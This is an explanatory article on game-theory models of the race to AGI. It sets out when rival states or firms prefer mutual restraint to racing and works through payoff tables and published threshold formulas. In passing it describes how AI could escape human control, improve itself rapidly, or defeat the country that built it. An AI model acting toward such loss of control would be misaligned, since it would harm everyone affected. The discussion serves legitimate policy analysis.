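# The perceived risk at which rivals in the race to AGI prefer mutual restraint

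## What the threshold is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Several companies want to build it before their competitors, and the United States and China each want to have it first. Many of the people building it think it could cause a catastrophe for everyone, including the winner, for instance if humans lost control of the system. Racing means developing AI at full speed, at the expense of safety work. Restraint means pausing or slowing development to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The threshold is the level of perceived risk above which each rival would rather they all hold back than keep racing.

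Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that once the feared catastrophe is likely or severe enough compared with the prize, a racer whose rival has stopped does better to stop as well. Many people doubt that this threshold matters in practice, because they expect that if one side stops, the other will not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues quote a version from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an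 enormous advantage to China".

### Best choices and equilibrium

In economics, a game specifies who chooses, what each can choose, and how much each possible outcome is worth to each of them, given as a number called a payoff. Here two sides, A and B, each either race or hold back without knowing the other's choice, which gives four outcomes. Each side prefers outcomes with higher payoffs, and the order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values.

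Suppose, for example, that reaching AGI first and safely is worth 1, seeing the rival do so is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to both. Restraint here means a full pause, and if both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that races against a paused rival gets there first, and if both race, each has an even chance. Suppose also that racing, by one side or both, brings a 5% chance of catastrophe. A side racing alone then has a 95% chance of getting 1 and a 5% chance of getting −9, which averages 0.5. The side that paused averages −1.4. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and the risk of catastrophe leaves each side with an average of −0.45. The table lists A's payoff first in each cell.

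| Risk 5% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| A races | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and 0.5 by racing. If B races, A gets −1.4 by holding back and −0.45 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to race, so the argument that they will not stop is correct here. Yet both would do better if both held back, since each would get 0 instead of −0.45. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

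Now raise the risk to 20% and leave everything else alone.

| Risk 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| A races | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too. If B races, A still does better to race, because its payoff is −1.8 rather than −2.6. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. This is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma or coordination game. The name comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but who will each chase a rabbit if they suspect that someone else is about to. With these payoffs, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 10%, the point at which racing against a paused rival is worth exactly as much as pausing.

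A third kind of game also requires assuming that two racers are more dangerous than one. For example, the risk might be 20% if one side races and 40% if both do.

| Risk 20% or 40% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| A races | −1, −2.6 | −3.6, −3.6 |

Each side now does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so this is a harmony game. Mutual restraint is the only equilibrium, and neither side has to trust the other. If a second racer added no danger, the example would not become a harmony game at any risk below 100%. A side that paused while its rival raced would face the same chance of catastrophe as if it had raced too, and it would also lose the race.

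### Three questions that people run together

In all three tables, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In the example, this holds at any risk above zero, because a race between equals has an average payoff of zero before counting the risk of catastrophe. It would not hold at very low risk if the gain from winning were larger than the loss from losing, since both sides could then expect to gain from the race itself. But preferring mutual restraint does not mean that either side will stop. At a risk of 5%, the leaders of both sides could sincerely say they wished everyone would stop, and both would still race.

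The cooperation threshold is the perceived risk above which a racer's best choice is restraint if the rival also holds back, which is 10% in the example. Above the threshold, neither side has a reason to leave a joint pause. But crossing it does not by itself start a pause, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium at 20%, and two sides already racing have no reason to be the first to stop.

The unilateral threshold is the perceived risk above which a state prefers restraint even if its rival keeps racing. Some models have no such threshold. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated route to AGI. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when the reward for accelerating outweighs the added danger that both countries share, and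 a coordination game when it does not. In both cases a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to, because both countries face the added danger as soon as either accelerates. A country that holds back alone still faces that danger and also gives up part of its chance of coming first. Roussel and colleagues find a unilateral threshold in a model where the risk depends on which side wins and how careful that side was. They calculate this threshold and the cooperation threshold separately for the leading and trailing states, which may have different reasons to stop.

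The unilateral threshold also isn't simply a stricter version of the cooperation threshold. If one racer creates a risk of 5% and two create 20%, A does better to race if its rival pauses (0.5 rather than 0) and to pause if its rival races (−1.4 rather than −1.8). This game is Chicken, and the danger is bluffing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other has to back down.

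Separating these questions removes part of the disagreement over a moratorium. The American Enterprise Institute objected to a country stopping alone, while Roussel and colleagues defend a moratorium that both powers observe. At a risk of 20% in the example, both positions are right, and the remaining dispute is whether either side could rely on the other to comply.

### Perceived risk and added risk

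The risk in these tables is the risk that decision-makers perceive. Jervis made this point about states and their security: "Decision makers act in terms of the vulnerability they feel". Roussel and colleagues say the same about the cost of losing control of an AI system. Rivals will race if they wrongly think the danger is small, and may stop unnecessarily if they overestimate it.

It also matters whether the two sides agree on the risk. Suppose A puts it at 20% and B at 5%. B does best by racing, whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects −2.6 from holding back and −1.8 from racing, so it races too. In this example, the less worried side decides the outcome unless the other can persuade it that the risk is higher. Abraham and colleagues make cooperation depend on a "common shared assessment" of the danger. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective quantity and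 leave differing beliefs to future work, which is a gap in a model meant to explain what governments will do.

The other qualification is that restraint can only remove the risk that racing adds, which is the probability of catastrophe if racing continues minus the probability under restraint. Abraham and colleagues build this into their model, where AGI arrives by either route and the shared cost arises only if somebody accelerates. Someone who expects disaster either way has no reason to slow down. Suppose, in the example, that A puts the total risk at 30% but thinks 25 points of it would remain in a joint pause, perhaps because dangerous systems already exist. Pausing together is then worth −2.25 to A, and racing against a paused rival is worth −2. A should race because racing adds only 5 points of risk, even though the total risk is three times the 10% at which the example turned into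 a stag hunt.

How much risk racing adds depends on the kind of restraint it is compared with. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing laboratories that face a 75% probability of catastrophe. That probability falls to 6% if they agree on the pace that is best for them jointly, but only to 47% if they can delay the arrival of advanced AI by no more than twelve months. Racing therefore adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the first agreement and 28 compared with the second. These figures depend on the model's calibration and deserve little weight as forecasts, but the gap between the two agreements shows why a claim about the threshold has to specify the kind of restraint.

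### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning comes from the study of nuclear war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined two sides that would both rather have peace but might each strike first out of fear of the other. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) made peace worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then gave each side some probability of attacking through accident or irrationality. As long as neither probability exceeds one half, both sides do best to refrain. If either does, the side facing that danger does better to strike first, the other side foresees this, and both attack. Behaviour changes abruptly at this critical value, without a gradual build-up of mutual fear. If both probabilities are high enough, the game becomes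 a prisoner's dilemma.

Schelling's threshold is the point at which players fear each other too much to maintain restraint. The threshold in the AGI race has the opposite effect, because developers may also fear the technology, and enough of that fear can support restraint.

Jervis used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to analyse the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. He listed five things that make cooperation more likely: more to gain from mutual restraint, more to lose from mutual defection, less to gain from exploiting the other side, less to lose from being exploited, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. In the example, raising the risk of catastrophe favours restraint in two of these ways, since it makes mutual racing worse and racing alone less rewarding. But it also discourages restraint by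 lowering the payoff for pausing alone from −1.4 to −2.6. Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but not if neither did, and he recommended building. Anyone who argues only from what the rival will do if we stop also leaves out the possibility of mutual restraint.

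For AI, the formal work starts with a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams give up safety to win. The model measures "enmity" between teams on a scale from 0 to 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs, a rival's victory at the top of that scale is as bad as a disaster, so no team can prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues removed that limit and had states choose between racing and pausing. With those two changes, the stag hunt appeared. They also fixed the risk from racing at 15% and asked how bad a catastrophe must be, rather than how likely, before states stop. Others had reached the trust dilemma by argument. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejected it, partly because a country that races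 makes its opponents more likely to race.

Fudenberg and Koh have since modeled two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, and their results fall into three ranges much like the three tables. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) finds instead that once a race is under way, a catastrophe shared by both sides cancels out when each side compares its options, so no catastrophe, however large, deters them.

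## Setting the payoffs: winning, losing, waiting and catastrophe

Before calculating a threshold, an analyst has to decide whose payoffs to write down and what holding back would involve. People who agree about how dangerous AGI is can still arrive at different thresholds because they made these choices differently.

### Who the players are

Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a contest between states, which they assume care mainly about survival, prosperity and their position among other states. They model only two states because so few have the computing power and talent to compete. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also ask what serves a country's own interest, as distinct from what would be best for the world. An American who thinks that Chinese dominance would be terrible for everyone may value an American victory more than the national interest alone would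 justify.

A company that loses to a competitor from the same country loses customers and its investors' money, but its owners go on living under the same government. Compared with catastrophe, losing is therefore much less bad for a company than for a state that fears foreign domination. But most of the harm from a catastrophe short of extinction would fall on people with no stake in the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than a government would.

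Leaders may also value winning differently from their citizens. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also let the few people who control it dominate their own. That makes winning less valuable to most citizens of a democracy, and possibly more valuable to whoever expects to be in control.

### What holding back involves

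The most demanding kind of restraint is a long halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. The paper acknowledges that countries would give up useful AI in the meantime and that the treaty could open some paths to authoritarian rule, though it describes that danger as smaller than on the current course.

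Roussel and colleagues model a temporary halt, in which a state gives up part of its chance of coming first. That loss matters less to a state with a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss milder agreements, such as compulsory safety tests and monitoring, that don't directly limit what companies may build. Each side would give up less under these agreements, but more of the risk would remain.

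How much a developer loses by pausing depends heavily on whether its rival pauses too. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading developer that pauses alone has about twelve months before the follower overtakes it. That figure is largely an assumption, because the model is calibrated with the follower six months behind and a catch-up time of twelve months. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of safety research to keep the risk below a fixed ceiling once development resumed, but the lead allows only twelve. On these assumptions, a developer that pauses alone gives up its lead and still doesn't make the technology safe enough. Rivals that pause together do not face this deadline, at least until a third developer catches up.

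### What winning is worth

The case for racing usually assumes that AGI gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world. On this view, AGI would automate most labour and speed up research, and the resulting economic and technological lead would become a military one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would be enough to dominate rivals. In their example, AI progress has numbered levels, and a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. The winner would need a large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. Followers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model or steal the model itself, since AI companies cannot currently keep out a determined state. A rival that expects to lose can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Military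 strength may also still depend on large numbers of weapons, which better software does not produce by itself.

The best reply is that AI might start improving itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control, in which case no country has the advantage. They do not claim to have settled the question. AI could also make model theft harder by improving computer security. There is similar disagreement about nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the worry that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such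 methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

These doubts make winning less valuable and losing less frightening. If the winner cannot dominate the others, the loser keeps its independence and may catch up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect in a series of tables. They begin with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing, which form a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then reduce the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race. The order of the payoffs doesn't change, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Finally, they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because of their doubts about decisive advantage, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

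Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 makes it equal to the payoff for mutual restraint, so a side gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. It still does better by racing if the rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. The game becomes a stag hunt only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. It might well do so, since a country racing alone can also cause a catastrophe, and the reduction from 4 to 3 reflects only the doubts about dominance.

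### Does the race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that a race would be disastrous for these reasons.

The first danger is war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might expect to win, but that would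 require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Chinese espionage would either erase the American lead or, if it failed, leave China with more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Only very rapid improvement could produce a decisive advantage, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up. But rapid improvement also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. The third danger is the concentration of power at home, which would undermine the democracy that an American project was supposed to defend.

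Whether these dangers make racing irrational depends on what a state expects its rival to do. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Racing therefore carries half the risk of the worst outcome, so a state that cares only about survival will race.

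If the United States were certain that China would not build superintelligence, it would hold back, because racing would only put its survival at risk. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that two such states face a stag hunt. But racing is not self-defeating for a state that distrusts its rival. Assuming that the winner gains a decisive advantage makes distrust more damaging, because losing is then as bad as catastrophe.

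The stag hunt also depends on states wanting nothing beyond survival. A state that values dominance or wealth for its own sake gets something from winning that it cannot get from mutual restraint, and it may consider that worth a 10% risk. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, the payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. The table produces a stag hunt only if the two payoffs for one side racing alone are swapped.

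War may also be less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues still think a state might attack if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An analyst can include the danger of war in the payoff for racing, weighted by its severity. For example, a 6% chance of a war one third as bad as catastrophe lowers that payoff by about as much as a 2% chance of catastrophe.

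### How bad catastrophe is compared with success

The economist Charles Jones has made the most explicit attempt to compare the two. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. A journal version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and additional money improves their lives less, so at some point another year of growth is no longer worth the danger. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. At the model's rates of growth and risk, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

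How long that takes depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If γ is 2, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1.

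In Jones's second model, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, people live for 100 years on average and consumption grows by 2% a year, which AI raises to 10%. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if lifespans stay the same and if AI doubles them. At that risk the expected gain equals the expected loss, so each figure also implies a ratio of the loss from extinction to the gain from success, shown in brackets.

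| γ | Lifespan stays at 100 years | Lifespan doubles to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% (1.9 times) | 57% (0.7 times) |
| 2 | 4.9% (19 times) | 29% (2.4 times) |
| 3 | 1.9% (about 50 times) | 26.5% (2.8 times) |

Faster growth hardly changes the cautious results. Even if AI immediately made everyone infinitely rich but did not lengthen their lives, the tolerable risk would be only 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3. The values of γ are assumptions, and Jones describes the annual risks in his first model as made up, so his contribution is to show which assumptions matter.

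Jones's results are hard to apply to a race because his model has a single decision-maker, who has no rival and cannot wait until the AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, the best choice was to pause first under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each individual faces the same danger either way. Many people would disagree, and he acknowledges that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to distinguish the two: people who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, which extinction makes impossible.

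### Why longer lives justify more risk

Longer lives have such a large effect in Jones's model because extra years do not lose value as extra consumption does. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money but a great deal from another century of life. Extra years can also be compared directly with the years a catastrophe would take away. Someone who has 20 years left, expects AI to raise that to 40, and cares only about the number of years should accept any risk of catastrophe below 50%.

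This person also loses more from waiting, because they may die before the pause ends. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly and pause briefly near the end, though a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom does not present this as a complete moral view, and in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

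It may still describe how some leaders think. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that, in general, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity. A company founder or president who hopes to live much longer thanks to AI could therefore have a higher threshold than the country as a whole. But selfishness alone doesn't produce this result. In Jones's model, rich people who expect only more money from AI should be less willing to gamble than poor people, because they have less use for the money.

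Giving more weight to future generations does not always make people more cautious either. Suppose γ is 2 and AI would make everyone infinitely rich. When Jones discounts the future less, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if lifespans double, because future generations would live longer too.

### The values in the example

In the example with payoffs of 1, −1, −9 and 0, the two sides are states and the pause is temporary.

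Winning safely is worth 1, which sets the scale because payoffs have no natural unit. Someone who doubts that AGI brings lasting dominance would narrow the gap between winning and losing, for example by making winning worth 0.5.

Losing is worth −1, as far below a joint pause as winning is above it. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world permanently would lower this number towards −9. Someone who expects the loser to keep its independence and share in the benefits would raise it towards zero or above. The value of losing doesn't affect the 10% threshold, because a side that races against a paused rival cannot lose, but it does affect how much a side risks by pausing alone.

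A joint pause is worth 0 because neither side gains on the other. On the scale that Roussel and colleagues use, a safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Adding 1 to each of the example's payoffs and then halving it converts them to that scale. The pause becomes 0.5, which is what a state would expect from an even chance of winning safely later, and catastrophe becomes −4. The main objection to valuing a pause at 0 is that waiting also causes harm, such as the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved. If that harm made a joint pause worth −0.2, the threshold would rise from 10% to 12%.

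The payoff for catastrophe is −9, mainly because this gives a round threshold of 10%. This value is also well inside the range of ratios in Jones's results. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse because it would also prevent all future generations might choose −99, which would lower the threshold to 1%. Someone who expects AI to double human lifespans and accepts Jones's model with γ = 2 would choose about −2.4, which would raise the threshold to 29%.

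## Calculating the threshold for a single decision

The simplest way to calculate the threshold is to assume that each side chooses only once, at the same time as its rival. Three published models do this. In all of them, mutual restraint is stable if the danger is great enough. They differ on how great it must be, and on whether any amount of danger would persuade a side to hold back while its rival races.

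### When racing alone always wins

Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in a tweet that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". Ash's reasoning is that, unlike with nuclear weapons, building AGI and using it are the same act, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. A short calculation in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much lower figure.

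Let V be the value of winning safely, D the size of the loss from a catastrophe, and q the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. The post assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds AGI, so a joint pause is worth 0. It also assumes that a side racing against a paused rival always gets there first. Racing alone is then worth

(1 − q)V − qD

and beats the pause as long as (1 − q)V is greater than qD. Adding qV to both sides of that inequality gives V > q(V + D). The cooperation threshold is therefore

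q = V / (V + D).

In the running example the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and with a catastrophe of −99 it is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Ash's 50% is correct only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold is higher for someone who thinks winning is better than catastrophe is bad. A commenter on the post suggested that some people might think this because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values. If winning were twice as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold would be 67%.

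If a joint pause has a value R other than 0, the same steps give a threshold of (V − R)/(V + D), so a pause worth −0.2 raises the example's threshold to 12%. If a model leaves out catastrophe, D is 0 and the threshold is 100%, so no pause is stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a model of this kind for the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Conditions for cooperation may appear only once the paper adds existential risks that accumulate.

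The payoff for losing does not appear in the formula because a lone racer cannot lose. If losing were worth −8 in the example, almost as bad as catastrophe, the threshold would still be 10%. But at a 20% risk, pausing while the rival races would be worth −8.2 instead of −2.6. Ash's fear of a rival who builds AGI in secret is therefore a reason to demand more trust before pausing, and does not change the threshold. For the same reason, the formula does not include the odds of winning a two-sided race.

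Even above the threshold, a side whose rival races is better off racing too, because only the winner's AI matters and a second racer adds no danger. In the example, the advantage of racing is 1 − q, which is 0.8 at a risk of 20%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.1 at 90%. It shrinks as the risk rises because winning is worth something only if no catastrophe follows, but it disappears only at 100%. The cost of catastrophe cancels out, as it does in Tan's model of a race already under way.

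The cancellation depends on an assumption that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. Without it, the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, and the post's author notes in the comments that mutual restraint could then be the only equilibrium across the whole upper range of risk. To see where that range begins in the example, suppose that each racing side has an independent probability q of losing control of its AI, and that a loser's uncontrolled AI causes catastrophe with probability k even when the winner's AI is safe. A side that joins the race gains 1 − q, as before, but it now adds a danger of kq(1 − q), which costs it nine times that amount. Pausing alone is the better choice when 9kq(1 − q) is greater than 1 − q, or

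q > 1/(9k).

If the loser's uncontrolled AI is certain to cause a catastrophe, the unilateral threshold is 11%, barely above the cooperation threshold. If the chance is one half, the threshold is 22%, and if it is one in nine or less, there is no unilateral threshold. The calculation also treats the two failures as independent. Rivals that train their systems by similar methods might fail for the same reason, in which case the second AI would add less danger and the unilateral threshold would be higher.

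### When the slower side can still win

Abraham and colleagues drop the assumption that a country racing alone is sure to win. If both countries in their model choose the same pace, baseline or accelerated, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other gets there first with probability x, which lies between 0 and one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which already combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be.

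Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Multiplying that by the winner's advantage W, meaning how much better it is to arrive first than second, gives the benefit of accelerating. The game is a stag hunt when the cost is larger than this benefit:

c > (0.5 − x)W.

If the rival accelerates instead, the country accelerates too, no matter how large c is, because it incurs c either way. Tan accepts the condition above, but only for countries that have not started racing.

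The formula is more favourable to restraint than Abraham and colleagues' summary of it, which compares the risks of acceleration with the advantage of being first. Because 0.5 − x is always less than one half, a shared cost equal to half the winner's advantage is always enough to make restraint preferable, and a smaller cost is enough if the slower country keeps a real chance of winning.

The example needs one adjustment, because a catastrophe there replaces the payoff from winning or losing, whereas Abraham and colleagues subtract it from that payoff. Let the side that holds back have a one-in-four chance of still arriving first. Without catastrophe, racing alone is then worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1), which is 0.5. With a probability q of catastrophe, it is worth

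0.5(1 − q) − 9q

and this falls to 0 when q is 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. So the threshold is roughly half of the 10% in the LessWrong post, because racing alone now buys half as much. It would be 8% if the careful side had one chance in ten of coming first, and 2% if it had four in ten.

A careful side would have a good chance only if restraint meant slowing down a little, but that might remove so little danger that even a low threshold would be hard to reach.

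The payoff for losing also matters again. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives in any case and that the country that comes second benefits from using it. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can therefore expect the average of the payoffs for first and second place. If losing in the example were worth 0 instead of −1, the joint baseline would be worth 0.5, racing alone would be worth 0.75(1 − q) − 9q, and the threshold would fall from 5% to under 3%. The same change makes no difference in the LessWrong post, where a joint pause means that nobody wins or loses.

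Once one country has accelerated, both incur c even if the careful one reaches AGI first. This is odd, because a country that worked carefully and won would presumably have built the safer system. Suppose instead that the danger depends only on how the winner behaved, and keep the careful country's one-in-four chance of winning. Racing alone then carries the risk only if the racer wins, which happens three times in four, so it is worth 0.5 − 7.5q, and the cooperation threshold rises to about 7%. Holding back while the rival races is worth −0.5 − 6q, and racing against it is worth −9q. The two are equal at a risk of 17%. Above that, a country does better to hold back even if its rival races, because it might win and would then win safely.

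### When the winner's care decides the risk

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues build their whole model on this last idea. Each state either pauses, with a safety level s of 1, or races with s = 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and in a catastrophe both states lose C. With W = 1 the winner takes everything, and with W = 0 it makes no difference who wins.

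In this model, a joint pause removes all danger and leaves each state's chance of coming first unchanged, so between equals it is worth 0.5 to each at W = 1. A pause that left some danger would need a higher C to justify it.

Racing alone improves a state's odds of coming first. The model multiplies those odds by e^B, where

B = (1 − s)/σ.

The higher σ (sigma) is, the less a faster pace improves a state's chance of winning. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds improve by a factor of about 4.5, so a state that had an even chance now has an 82% chance, and the state that paused has 18%. In the formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds superintelligence, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

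To find the cooperation threshold, let P be a state's chance of winning if both behave alike and P^R its chance if it races alone. Racing alone raises its chance of collecting the winner's advantage, and that gain is worth (P^R − P)W. It also exposes the state to a catastrophe in a fraction 1 − s of the cases it wins, and each time it falls from 1 to −C. That loss is worth P^R(1 − s)(1 + C). The state pauses when the loss is larger than the gain, which happens when

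C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − P/P^R) − 1.

At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6, so a catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

The unilateral threshold compares pausing and racing against a rival that races. Let P^S be the chance of winning for a state that pauses in that situation. Racing would raise its chance from P^S to P, but each win would be safe only with probability s, so the gain is (P − P^S)sW. The extra danger comes only from the cases in which the state would have won anyway, and won safely. In all the others the rival's haste has already created the risk. The state therefore pauses when P^S(1 − s)(1 + C) is larger than the gain, or

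C > sW/(1 − s) × (P/P^S − 1) − 1.

With the same numbers, this is about 8.9. One intermediate line in the paper's derivation has the wrong sign, but its final formulas are correct.

The unilateral figure is much higher because a state that holds back alone makes the world safer in only 18% of cases, and it gives up much of its chance of winning to do so.

The table shows how the threshold for two equal states changes with the assumptions. Each threshold is a value of C, given as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

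| Assumptions | Chance of winning by racing alone | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Doubling σ halves the cooperation threshold and cuts the unilateral threshold by three quarters. A state that holds back alone now wins 32% of the time instead of 18%, so it gives up less of its chance of winning and its caution matters more often. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7, which leaves the loser with 0.3, reduces the gain from winning without changing either state's odds.

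The catastrophe in the running example measures 4 on this scale, which is above the cooperation threshold in every row. When σ is 0.1, it is below the unilateral threshold and the example is a stag hunt, but when σ is 0.2, it is above that threshold and each state pauses whatever the other does. Whether two rivals need to trust each other therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the same argument for general readers and says that a moratorium becomes stable when the expected payoff of racing "turns negative". That condition is stricter than necessary. In the first row, racing against a paused rival stops being the best choice when C reaches 1.6, where racing and a joint pause are both worth 0.5. The payoff of racing is negative only when C is above 5.7.

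### When one side is ahead

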